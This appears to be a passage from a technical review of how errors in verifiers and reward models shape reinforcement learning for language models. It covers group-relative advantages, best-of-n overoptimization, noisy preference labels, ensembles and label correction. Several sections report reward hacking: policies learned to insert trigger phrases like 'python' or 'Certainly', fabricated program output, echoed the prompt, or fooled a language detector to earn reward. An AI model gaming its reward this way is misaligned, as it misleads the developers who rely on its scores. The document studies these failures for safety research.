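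False positives also did more harm than false negatives in the two conditions with J = 0.3. Rad and colleagues explain this with the late-stage formulas, but those predict faster learning when there are no false negatives, the opposite of what happened. The term J/σ explains the result better. At the starting accuracy of 12.8%, σ is 0.19 with false negatives only and 0.44 with false positives only, so the equation predicts learning about 2.3 times as fast with false negatives only. When the verifier never accepts a wrong answer, a reward is rare and stands out from the rest of the group.

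The real advantage is probably smaller than 2.3. If all problems were equally hard, 73% of groups in the false-negative condition would initially have no accepted answer among the eight, and a group with identical rewards provides no training signal. The equation omits this effect because it describes average behavior in very large groups.

Many developers also add a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's outputs become less like those of the original model. Rad and colleagues turned it off in their experiment, but their theory covers it. With the penalty, training settles where the effects of the reward and the penalty balance. A smaller J weakens the effect of the reward, so noise lowers the final accuracy however long training lasts.

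*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors and notes results that J doesn't predict. One Llama model collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped, although J was 0.4. One Qwen model improved by 21 points on a mathematics benchmark when trained on random rewards, which should have taught it nothing. Researchers still disagree about why, but what a model learned before this training clearly matters too.

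### When the more accurate verifier is worse to train on

J describes training well only if a verifier is equally likely to accept any wrong answer. Suppose a policy initially answers half of its questions correctly, and 5% of its wrong answers contain the phrase "it is easy to verify that". A developer can choose between two verifiers. The random verifier misjudges 20% of answers, regardless of content. The phrase verifier accepts every wrong answer that contains the phrase and makes no other errors, so it misjudges 2.5% of all answers.

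| | Average reward, random verifier | Average reward, phrase verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 0.8 | 1 |
| Wrong answer without the phrase | 0.2 | 0 |
| Wrong answer with the phrase | 0.2 | 1 |
| Error rate at the start | 20% | 2.5% |
| J at the start | 0.6 | 0.95 |

Adding the phrase doesn't affect the random verifier's rewards, so the policy can raise its average reward only by answering correctly more often. With the phrase verifier, adding the phrase to a wrong answer raises its reward from 0 to 1, the same gain as solving the problem.

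The policy is most likely to learn this on hard questions. On a question it gets right half the time, the phrase verifier accepts 20 correct answers for every wrong one. But on a question it gets right 1% of the time, the verifier accepts about five wrong answers with the phrase for every correct one, so training mainly reinforces the phrase. Because the same network answers every question, it can start using the phrase on easier ones too.

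If the phrase eventually appears in every answer, the phrase verifier accepts everything and J falls to 0. If half of the answers are still wrong, its error rate has risen from 2.5% to 50%, although the verifier hasn't changed. The random verifier's error rate is still 20%.

The phrase verifier would score better on the usual consistency checks, because it always repeats its verdict. If the random verifier makes fresh errors each time, two of its verdicts on the same answer disagree 32% of the time. But a majority vote over three verdicts would cut the random verifier's error rate to about 10%, while repeating the phrase verifier would not improve it. The phrase verifier is still the better choice for grading a finished model that never trained on its scores, because its error rate then stays at 2.5%.

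Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable if the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. A trigger that the policy never writes does no harm. They also point out that nobody has yet extended the theory of J to exploitable errors, although experiments with planted triggers have produced outcomes ranging from a delay to complete collapse.

### Picking the best of many noisy scores

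Random errors give the policy nothing to learn, but they still do harm when someone uses the scores to choose an answer. Suppose a system writes 16 answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Their true quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and each score is the true quality plus independent noise, also with a standard deviation of 1.

The highest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.77, so a perfect rater would find an answer with an average quality of 1.77. The noisy scores have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41, so the highest one averages 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.50. To find the quality behind that score, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula

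expected quality = score × (variance of quality) / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

when both averages are zero and both distributions are normal. Half of the variance in the scores comes from quality, so the chosen answer's quality averages only 1.25, and the score overstates it by another 1.25. Picking from 16 answers with this rater is about as good as picking from six with a perfect one. To reach an average quality of 1.77, the noisy rater would need about 100 answers. Averaging four independent scores per answer would raise the quality of the pick from 1.25 to 1.58.

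The rater in this example has no bias, so each answer's score is right on average. The winning score is still too high on average, because the winner tends to be an answer with a positive random error. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that this happens whenever people choose the option with the highest estimate and take that estimate at face value. The effect is largest when the options are nearly equal. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction gives figures for three options, with errors that have a standard deviation of 1. The winning estimate is 0.85 too high on average if the true values are equal, 0.54 if they are one unit apart and 0.21 if they are two units apart.

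Their remedy is to shrink each estimate toward the value one would expect without that estimate. In the example with 16 answers, halving every score corrects the overstatement but doesn't change which answer is chosen, because every score is equally noisy. The choice can change when some scores are noisier than others. A score of 2.5 with a noise standard deviation of 1 shrinks to 1.25, while a score of 2.0 with a noise standard deviation of 0.5 shrinks only to 1.6, so the second answer is chosen.

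Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the same effect in language models that rewrite their own instructions. At each step, a small Qwen model proposed four new versions, and the system kept the best one if it scored higher than the current version on a fixed set of test items. With 16 items, the final version's score was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on 600 new items. With 256 items, the difference was 1 to 5 points. Testing the first and last versions on 64 fresh items removed the average overstatement, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

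### Errors that occasionally become huge

When rating noise is normally distributed, outputs with higher scores are always better on average, though by less than the scores suggest. If such noise were the only problem, true quality would keep rising as a developer optimized harder for the score. But in experiments by Gao and colleagues, it rose and then fell. They used a large reward model in place of human labelers, and it always labeled the output it scored higher as the winner, so random label flips can't have caused the fall. They conclude that either the errors weren't normally distributed or there was another kind of error.

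Suppose one output in 1,000 is rated hundreds of points too high, and the rest have almost no error. Among 16 outputs, there is less than a 2% chance that any has such an error. Among 10,000, about ten will, and the output with the largest error will almost certainly win. Its true quality will be about average, so the larger search removes the benefit of choosing by rating.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this for heavy-tailed errors, whose chance of exceeding a given size falls more slowly than any exponential. With such errors, some policies get an arbitrarily high reward while producing outputs no better than the original model's. A KL penalty doesn't rule these policies out, because a policy can raise its average reward enormously by producing an extreme output very rarely, and so stay close to the original model. If the errors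 are light-tailed and independent of quality, loosening the penalty can raise true quality without limit.

The proof shows that such policies exist, but not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues also examined two open reward models and found scores that mostly looked light-tailed, though one test was ambiguous. They measured whole scores rather than errors, and doubt that real errors are independent of quality. A reward with a fixed maximum, such as the phrase verifier's maximum of 1, rules out huge errors but can still be exploited.

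Later work tries to adapt the choice to the errors. *Whether or Where?* (2026) describes a method called Best-of-Tails, which estimates how heavy the reward's tail is and uses the estimate to decide how cautiously to select.

### How chance errors in labels become fixed

A reward model turns random errors in its training labels into errors that repeat. Suppose people have no preference between answers with bullet points and answers in plain paragraphs. Ten labelers each compare such a pair, and by chance seven pick the bullet points. A split at least this uneven happens about a third of the time. The best-fitting score gap is ln(7/3), or 0.85, so the reward model adds 0.85 to answers with bullet points.

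This error is noise in the labeling process, because another ten labelers might have favored paragraphs. But the developer trains the reward model once and then uses it to score every output. If reinforcement learning adds no new human labels, as with InstructGPT, the policy gets the same bonus for bullet points on every prompt and can learn to use them to raise its score. Rerunning the reward model would not reveal the error, because it would give the same score each time. A second reward model, trained on different labels, would be more likely to reveal it.

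More labels make each chance error smaller. With 1,000 comparisons instead of ten, the standard error of the fitted gap falls from 0.63 to 0.06. But a policy can exploit many small errors at once. Suppose a reward model learns about 100 irrelevant features of style, each from its own 1,000 comparisons. The average size of the chance error is about 0.05 per feature. A policy that adopts the version of each feature that the reward model favors gains about 5 points of reward without becoming better. By comparison, a response that labelers really prefer 90% of the time earns only 2.2 points more than the alternative.

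Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, put a limit on how much optimization a given number of labels can support. In their model, the true improvement is at most roughly

σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(sM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of quality, K is how far the policy may move from the original model (measured by KL divergence), M is the number of comparisons, and s is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds ln(sM), moving further from the original model no longer raises the limit, and the policy risks exploiting errors instead. Labels help slowly. Even if every response is relevant, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the limit by only 12%.

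The same upper limit applies to error-free labels, so careful labelers can't remove the problem entirely. A finite set of comparisons leaves some cases uncovered, and the reward model's predictions for those cases are fixed too. In experiments with preferences from a large reward model, the predicted pattern explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results.

Researchers in other fields make the same mistake of trusting a fitted model to evaluate the choices it recommends. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) examined 55 papers on data-driven decisions in the journal *Management Science* and found that all but two did this. Authors often argued that their models were accurate and stable. But optimization tends to select the cases that a model overrates, and these may be too rare to affect its average accuracy.

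### When consistency matters more than average accuracy

A rater can be right on average and still be unreliable on any one case. Whether a consistent but biased rater is more useful depends partly on how many scores go into each decision. Suppose one rater has no bias and a noise standard deviation of 2, while another is always about one point too harsh and has a noise standard deviation of 0.5. The error equation gives their mean squared errors after averaging independent scores:

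| Scores averaged | Unbiased, noisy rater | Biased, consistent rater |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.06 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 1.02 |

The consistent rater is much better when only one score is used. When four or more scores are averaged, the noisy rater is better, provided its errors are independent. Averaging several judges helps less if they share errors.

Consistency also matters more when people compare scores over time. If a judge gives every answer five points too many, a developer can still use it to tell whether this month's model is better than last month's. This works only if the judge stays the same and its error is the same for both models. If the new model writes longer answers and the judge overrates length, the new model can score higher even if its answers are no better.

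A constant error also cancels in rankings, preference labels and GRPO's group averages, but not when scores have to reach a fixed pass mark. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) makes this distinction in a model of how errors pass through a series of decisions. In one simulation, 100 candidates competed for 10 places while the average quality of the pool drifted unnoticed. Taking the top ten captured 96% of the quality that perfect selection would have found. With a fixed pass mark, the figure fell from 85% to 64%, mostly because places went unfilled. A judge that gradually became harsher would leave places empty in the same way.

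If a judge's harshness is stable, evaluators can measure it on answers with known scores and lower the pass mark to match. For a judge that always scores two points too low, a pass mark of 7 becomes 5. Moving the pass mark can't correct random errors, because they raise some scores and lower others.

These advantages disappear when a policy trains on the scores and the stable error favors something the policy can produce, because a consistent rater rewards that output every time. Making the rater noisier wouldn't solve this. If the phrase verifier also flipped 20% of its verdicts at random, a wrong answer would score 0.8 on average with the phrase and 0.2 without it, so the policy would still have a reason to learn the phrase. The developer has to find and remove the error. An accuracy test on the original model's answers may miss it, but repeating the test on the policy's answers during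 training is more likely to catch it, because the error becomes more common in those answers once the policy starts to exploit it.

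## Experiments with reward models trained on noisy preference labels

Reward models can learn a good deal from labels with random errors. Researchers have measured how much by deliberately corrupting some of the labels in a preference dataset and testing the models trained on it.

### Corrupting labels on purpose

In the dataset HelpSteer2, people marked how one answer compared with another on a seven-step scale from −3 (significantly worse) to +3 (significantly better). In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) replaced some of these labels with random ones and trained a reward model on the result. In separate tests, they shifted labels by one step instead. The table shows how often the reward models gave the better answer the higher score on two benchmarks, where guessing would score about 50%.

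| Labels altered | Random labels, RewardBench | Random labels, RM-Bench | Shifted labels, RewardBench | Shifted labels, RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 65.4% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 80.4% | 65.5% | 82.8% | 67.3% |
| 50% | 75.7% | 62.9% | 82.9% | 66.9% |
| 75% | 72.2% | 59.7% | 80.8% | 65.5% |
| 100% | 53.2% | 45.2% | 84.6% | 64.7% |

Replacing half the labels with random ones reverses only about 21% of the preferences, because a random label gets the preference right three times in seven, declares a tie once in seven and reverses it three times in seven.

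Small differences in the table probably mean little, because the study reports no error bars. Shifting every label gave a higher RewardBench score than shifting none, so gaps of three or four points may be variation between training runs. Scores on parts of the benchmark vary even more. The model trained entirely on random labels got 66.8% of the reasoning pairs right, while the one trained with half its labels intact got 61.9%. The first model can't have learned anything about reasoning from its labels, but it may have picked up an accidental preference for some feature that is more common in the better answers.

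Afsharrad and colleagues say the one-step changes, which they call "systematic shift noise", model annotators who consistently misjudge how strong a preference is. But they moved each affected label up or down with equal probability, which is closer to noise than to bias. The shifts also never reverse a preference. "Slightly better" can become "better" or a tie, but not "slightly worse".

Some systematic errors would also be harmless. If every annotator said "significantly better" when they meant "better", the reward model could learn that the top label stands for a smaller gap, and its rankings wouldn't change. A systematic error does harm when it depends on the content of the answers. If annotators shifted every label two steps toward the longer answer, a shorter answer that was slightly better (+1) would be labeled "slightly worse" (−1), and the reward model would learn to prefer longer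 answers. The experiment didn't test this kind of error.

An older study, *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024), measured the damage to the policy. The researchers had a large reward model label pairs of summaries and chatbot replies, then corrupted 5% to 50% of the labels. They trained a small language model directly on these pairs and used the same reward model to count how often its outputs beat those of the original model.

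With less than 30% of labels wrong, each additional 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. The attenuation formula from the previous section predicts this pattern. Going from 10% to 20% noise removes a quarter of the remaining signal, while going from 40% to 50% removes all of it. Training still helped slightly with 45% of labels wrong, but with 50% it made the model worse. Stronger penalties for moving away from the original model didn't reduce the damage.

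Gao, Alon and Metzler also compared purely random flips with flips concentrated on close pairs and flips caused by random errors in the scores. All three did similar harm at the same overall rate. In Yu's experiments, described earlier, flips near ties were much less harmful, so the effect may depend on the task or the training method. None of the three kinds of noise favored a particular type of answer, so this study didn't test harmful systematic errors either.

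### Estimates of noise in public datasets

Gao, Alon and Metzler put the share of noisy labels in real preference data at 20% to 40%, and they cite a range of 19% to 37% for human labels on MT-Bench. These match the disagreement rates described earlier for people labeling MT-Bench, which were 19% without ties and 37% with them. The range therefore seems to count every disagreement between two people as a wrong label, including cases where one of them declared a tie. This would overstate the error rate even if every disagreement came from carelessness, because two labelers who each err at random just under 11% of the time disagree on 19% of pairs.

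Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, used Cleanlab, a program that compares each label with a model's prediction and flags labels that are probably wrong. Their estimates vary enormously:

| Dataset | Labeled by | Labels flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.1% |
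| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's dataset) | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

A flagged label fits poorly with the rest of the data, according to the model, but it may still be correct. The HH-RLHF count covers 321,600 samples, about twice the number of pairs in the training data, so the researchers probably treated each answer as a separate item labeled "chosen" or "rejected". A model given only one answer has no information about the answer it was compared with, so a good answer that lost to an excellent one would look like a labeling error. This could explain much of the difference from HelpSteer, where people rated each answer on its own.

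The agreement between reward models and human labels is also a reason to doubt that 39% of the comparisons in HH-RLHF are wrong. If they were, a perfect rater would match the recorded labels only 61% of the time. When Yeh and colleagues scored pairs from this dataset with eight reward models, the human label matched the preference of at least half of the models on about 74% of pairs. The models may have learned some of the labelers' errors, but they would have to share many of them for 39% to be plausible.

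Cleanlab can also miss errors that labelers make consistently. If they overrate long answers, for example, a model can learn to predict those labels, and Cleanlab won't flag them. PKU-SafeRLHF's 1.4% therefore shows that its labels are predictable, though they may still be wrong.

These estimates assume that each item has one true label, so they also count legitimate disagreement as error. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of noise in which both replies are appropriate, one practical and one reassuring. The paper treats the practical reply as the true preference, so if an annotator values reassurance more, their label counts as noise.

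Estimates of the noise rate can affect which labels a reward model is trained on. SelectiveRM, which Pan and colleagues propose in the paper with the Cleanlab figures, ignores a share of the labels equal to the estimated noise rate. A developer who used it on HH-RLHF with the published estimate would discard 39% of the labels, probably including many correct ones.

### Training on pairs that divide labelers

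Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested whether the pairs on which everyone agrees make the best training data, as they would if disagreement were only noise. They trained four reward models, each on 2,000 pairs of summaries that more than one person had compared. One set had the pairs with the highest agreement, one had those with the lowest, one covered a range of agreement, and one was random.

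The model trained on pairs with a range of agreement was the most accurate on 1,267 other pairs. The model trained on the lowest-agreement pairs was clearly the worst. This is unsurprising, because any single label is arbitrary when people are evenly divided, as they were on one pair in the original dataset that split 22 people 11 to 11. The high-agreement pairs had reliable labels, but Gooding and Mansoor argue that people tend to agree when the difference in quality is obvious, so a model learns little about finer distinctions from these pairs.

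A range of agreement wasn't better for everything. The researchers also compared the reward models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries:

| Expert criterion | Rank correlation, range of agreement | Rank correlation, highest agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Coherence | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Fluency | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Factual consistency | 0.35 | 0.75 |

A developer mainly worried about false statements might therefore prefer the high-agreement data. The results come from one small experiment on summaries, so it is safer to conclude only that dropping every contested pair can remove useful information.

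### Inconsistent reward models

A standard reward model gives the same text the same score each time, apart from tiny rounding differences. Its scores become inconsistent when someone rewords the text or retrains the model.

The benchmark *RMGAP* (2026) tests whether reward models and AI judges rank answers the same way across paraphrases. Accuracy turned out to be a poor guide to consistency:

| Model and method | Accuracy on pairs | Ranking consistency |
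|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a trained reward model | 70.0% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking all the answers at once | 69.8% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3-235B, scoring each answer separately | 58.1% | 40.0% |

The first two are almost equally accurate, but the trained reward model is far more consistent. For Qwen3-235B, scoring answers one at a time made the rankings more consistent but less accurate.

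Reward models can also be too stable when their input changes. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) reports that deleting the question and leaving only the proposed solutions changed reward models' rankings relatively little, while deleting the first half of the solution steps changed them much more. A reward model that barely uses the question could consistently give high scores to well-reasoned solutions to the wrong problem.

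Training the same reward model twice also gives different results. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings. The models' scores for a single answer about who created Superman varied widely. The researchers attribute such differences partly to limited data and partly to randomness in training.

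Bradley-Terry training determines only the gaps between scores, so a retrained reward model can give an answer a different score and still rank answers the same way. To find out whether retraining matters, researchers have to compare the gaps or the rankings.

### What ensembles correct

A developer can combine several reward models into an ensemble and either average their scores or lower an answer's reward when the models disagree about it. Coste et al. (2023) and Eisenstein et al. (2023) studied ensembles as a defense against policies that exploit a reward model's errors. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong et al. (2026) credit this work with making rewards more robust, but note that ensembles require training and running several large models.

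Banerjee and colleagues show in a simulation why disagreement between models is useful information. A policy chooses among three answers, and the worst one has the least certain score. Training on the scores alone left the policy worse than choosing at random in 39% of trials. When training also took the uncertainty into account, this happened in 0.15% of trials. The researchers chose the true rewards and the uncertainties, so the example shows only that the effect can be large. In their experiments with language models, they trained 80 policies with each method for every combination of policy and reward model. The method that accounted for uncertainty gave less variable results.

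Averaging alone has brought smaller gains. Duan and colleagues compared an ensemble with a single reward model on four test sets, using two base models and two amounts of training data. The ensemble was more accurate in 14 of the 16 comparisons, but by less than one percentage point on average. Their method, which uses one model and builds each score from a small number of non-negative factors, gained about five points. It was also less sensitive to noise. With 40% of the labels corrupted, it was about as accurate as a standard reward model trained with 10% to 20% corrupted.

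Ensembles can't remove errors that all their members share. If ten reward models all add one point to long answers, their average adds the point too. Penalizing disagreement between their scores doesn't help either, because all ten scores include the same bonus.

Reward models trained on the same labels could plausibly share a bias. Duan and colleagues tested a standard reward model on pairs in which the worse answer was deliberately longer and better formatted. It picked the better answer 33.6% of the time, well below chance. Its scores correlated with length at 0.49, compared with 0.12 for their own method. Training more copies of the standard model on the same data would probably reproduce the preference for length.

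### Modeling how much people disagree

The Bradley-Terry model can represent a split among labelers only by giving the two answers similar scores. A variance-aware reward model instead gives each answer an average score r and a standard deviation s, which represents how much opinions of it vary. The probability that someone prefers A to B is then

P(A over B) = Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two answers can now have very different average scores and still divide people, if opinions of them vary widely.

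But comparisons alone can't determine these numbers. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that doubling every r and every s leaves all the probabilities unchanged. They solve this by adding two labels to each answer, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and a high one. Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and an answer has an 84% chance of exceeding the first and a 50% chance of exceeding the second. Its average must be 1, and the low threshold is one standard deviation below that, so its standard deviation must be 2.

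The table shows RewardBench accuracy after training on two datasets with several labels per pair. The extra labels came from an existing reward model or from AI judges.

| Reward model | Trained on MultiPref | Trained on HelpSteer3 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 71.7% | 79.4% |
| Average and spread, comparisons only | 73.2% | 78.7% |
| Average and spread, with threshold labels | 78.4–82.1% | 79.9–83.8% |

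Without the threshold labels, modeling the spread made little difference. The Bradley-Terry models didn't get these labels, so the improvement might come mostly from the outside raters' knowledge. But on a second benchmark, PPE-P, one of the models with threshold labels scored 58.2%, lower than the 59.3% scored by the Bradley-Terry model trained on MultiPref.

Another test gives better evidence that the spread itself is useful. When Fang and colleagues chose the best of several answers, lowering the scores of answers with a wide spread led to better choices, according to a separate reward model. But this rule favors answers that everybody finds acceptable over answers that some users love and others hate, and whether that is an improvement depends on whom the system serves.

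### Correcting labels with a small clean set

CleanRM, the method in the second paper by Pan and colleagues, keeps all the noisy labels and tries to undo their errors. It works with single answers labeled good (1) or bad (0). Let μ be the chance that a good answer gets a bad label, and ν the chance that a bad answer gets a good one. For a recorded label r, the corrected label is

(r − ν) / (1 − μ − ν)

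The denominator is J, the share of the signal that remains after the errors. If μ is 30% and ν is 10%, a recorded 1 becomes 1.5 and a recorded 0 becomes about −0.17. A truly good answer gets 1.5 in 70% of cases and −0.17 in the other 30%, which averages to 1. A truly bad answer averages 0. CleanRM then applies an equivalent correction to the training loss. The correction is right only on average, and when J is close to zero the corrected labels become very large, whether positive or negative, so training needs many more labels.

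Error rates differ between answers, and noisy labels alone generally can't reveal them. CleanRM therefore uses a small set of trusted labels, 5% of the training data in the main experiments. A network estimates μ and ν for each answer, and training adjusts the estimates until the corrected labels match the trusted labels of similar answers.

Pan and colleagues added noise to three datasets and tested the method on them. The table gives R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

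| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Same error rate for every answer | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Best competing method | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| CleanRM | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

Estimating a separate error rate for each answer accounted for much of the improvement. CleanRM also improved policies trained with its rewards. A Qwen3 model trained this way gave safe responses to 79% of harmful requests on the HarmBench benchmark, compared with 67% without correction and 75% with the best competing method.

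The added noise may have been easier to correct than real noise. The researchers used a reward model to choose which labels to flip, so the errors followed a pattern that a similar model could learn. Their "clean" labels were the datasets' own ratings, divided into good and bad. The experiments show that CleanRM can undo errors the researchers added, but they don't show that it can find errors already in the data.

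With real data, a developer would have to pay for trusted labels, for example from experts. Five percent of a dataset the size of HelpSteer is about 1,400 labels. If the experts share the other labelers' preference for long answers, the correction won't remove it. If the experts' values differ from those of the other labelers, the correction will treat the difference as error and train the reward model toward the experts' view.

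## Experiments that inject errors into the reward during reinforcement learning

Other researchers corrupt the reward while a policy is training on it. They usually use math or programming tasks, where a nearly perfect verifier can measure the policy's true accuracy while the policy learns from a less accurate one. Training on a verifier's verdicts is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

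### How group-relative training uses the verdicts

Most of these experiments use GRPO or a close variant. The policy writes several answers to the same question, the verifier marks each one, and GRPO compares each answer with its group:

advantage = (the answer's reward − the group's average reward) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Suppose the policy writes four answers and only the first is right.

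| Verifier's behavior | Rewards | Advantage of the right answer | Advantages of the wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 1, 0, 0, 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 each |
| Accepts one wrong answer | 1, 1, 0, 0 | +1 | +1, −1, −1 |
| Rejects the right answer | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 each |
| Reverses all four verdicts | 0, 1, 1, 1 | −1.73 | +0.58 each |

If the verifier accepts a wrong answer, training encourages it as strongly as the right one.

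### Planted errors in an arithmetic task

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract long decimals, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Each of the 500 training steps used 64 new questions, with four answers per question. The researchers set the difficulty so that both models started at roughly 20% accuracy and reached about 90% when trained with a perfect verifier.

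They then added one kind of error to the verifier in each run. Random errors affected a fixed share of right or wrong answers regardless of content, while systematic errors depended on what the answer contained. For example, one verifier rejected right answers that contained "\\[", a marker that opens a displayed formula, and another accepted any answer that contained the word "python". The table shows each model's true accuracy on 500 new questions.

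| Planted error | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 20% of wrong answers at random | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 20% of right answers at random | 85.3% | 89.2% |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers with the formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
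| Rejects right answers without the formula marker | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer with "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer with "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning, but the delay could still leave a model behind when training stopped. OLMo finished 13.5 points behind when the verifier rejected half of its right answers.

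Systematic false negatives did little harm because only right answers earned a reward, and the policy could learn to avoid the rejections. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every right answer written in English, which at first was nearly all of them. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to add repeated words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both then improved at arithmetic.

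False positives had worse effects. When the right answer was 79.637, the verifier with the 10% tolerance accepted anything from about 72 to 88. By about step 50, it was accepting nearly all of the policy's wrong answers, so almost every answer in a group got the same reward and accuracy stopped rising.

The two trigger words led to very different results because they came with different behavior. With "Certainly", Qwen started its answer with the word and then mostly reasoned correctly. With "python", it wrote a short program and made up the output, reporting about −33.05 for the sum above. The "python" training removed a skill the model had started with. Before training, Qwen found the right answer at least once in 16 attempts on 86% of questions, but afterward it did so on only 4%.

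### Why the initial error rate didn't predict the outcome

Egashira and colleagues measured a trigger's link to success with its conditional advantage. They took the answers that contained the trigger and averaged the advantages that a perfect verifier would give them. A positive value means that answers with the trigger tend to be better than the rest of their group. They then trained OLMo 51 times, each time with a verifier that accepted any answer containing a particular three-word phrase. Four of the phrases show the pattern:

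| Phrase | Share of answers with it before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

The phrases "reason step by" and "to the result" were almost equally common at the start, so their verifiers would have had similar error rates. But "reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the policy learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering. "To the result" fits naturally into a correct calculation, so training on it only caused a plateau. "Let me verify" was as weakly linked to success as "reason step by", but it was rarer, and it disappeared as the policy learned to answer correctly without it.

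As with the earlier phrase verifier, an error rate measured before training is based on answers that the policy will soon stop writing. It also counts all errors equally, whether they reward a harmless habit or one that ruins the policy. Another test halved the range of near misses that the verifier accepted, keeping only those above the right answer or only those below it. The new verifier made fewer errors at the start but produced a worse policy, especially with OLMo, probably because it pushed the policy to overestimate or underestimate every sum.

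The damage also depends on how reliably the trigger works. When "python" earned a false reward only 80% of the time, learning was much slower but didn't fully collapse. At 50%, the policy didn't exploit the word at all. One likely reason is that a made-up program then earned about 0.5 on average, less than a policy earns by answering most questions correctly. Lower reliability wouldn't protect against a trigger that a policy can add to right answers without making them wrong, such as "Certainly".

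The same verifier can also be harmless for one policy and damaging for another. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5 never wrote "python", so that verifier trained it as well as a perfect one. But rewarding near misses, which had caused the original models to plateau, made this one worse at most settings. It could already get close to the right answer, so the reward provided little incentive to improve.

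The main pattern held across three repeats, two other training algorithms and a larger OLMo model with 32 billion parameters. All these tests used one arithmetic task with simple, invented errors, so they are better evidence that the pattern can occur than of how often it occurs with real verifiers.

### Flipped verdicts and wrong answer keys

Two 2026 papers appear to conflict on how much reward error a policy can tolerate. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short programming problems with three tests each. The reward was the share of tests a program passed. In the main experiment, they selected some of the problems and reversed every test result for all 16 of the model's answers to each one.

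When up to 20% of groups were reversed, scores on 90 other problems stayed within 1 percentage point of the score without errors. With 30% reversed, they fell by about 2 points. The true losses could be somewhat larger, since the 95% interval at 20% reversed runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Best scores fell by 8 points with 40% reversed and by 30 points with 50% reversed.

The results were worse when the errors affected answers separately. The table gives the best scores when each kind of reversal had a 10% chance of occurring. Most of the figures for partial reversals come from one or two runs.

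| What the researchers reversed | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.0% | 90.5% |
| All results for all 16 answers | 89.1% | 90.0% |
| One test's results for all 16 answers | 89.3% | 89.1% |
| All results for one answer | 86.4% | 86.6% |
| Single test results | 85.4% | 87.5% |

Plesner and colleagues explain why reversing whole groups does so little harm. Reversing a group flips the sign of every advantage in it, so reversing 10% of groups leaves 80% of the signal on average, as with randomly flipped preference labels.

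Separate errors can also create a training signal where there should be none. If all 16 answers are right, a perfect verifier gives them equal rewards and the policy doesn't change. The rewards are also equal if every verdict in the group is reversed. But if each verdict separately has a 10% chance of flipping, at least one will flip in 81% of such groups, and training will then push the policy away from a right answer. Although these pushes cancel out on average, they make training noisier and become more common as the policy gets more questions right.

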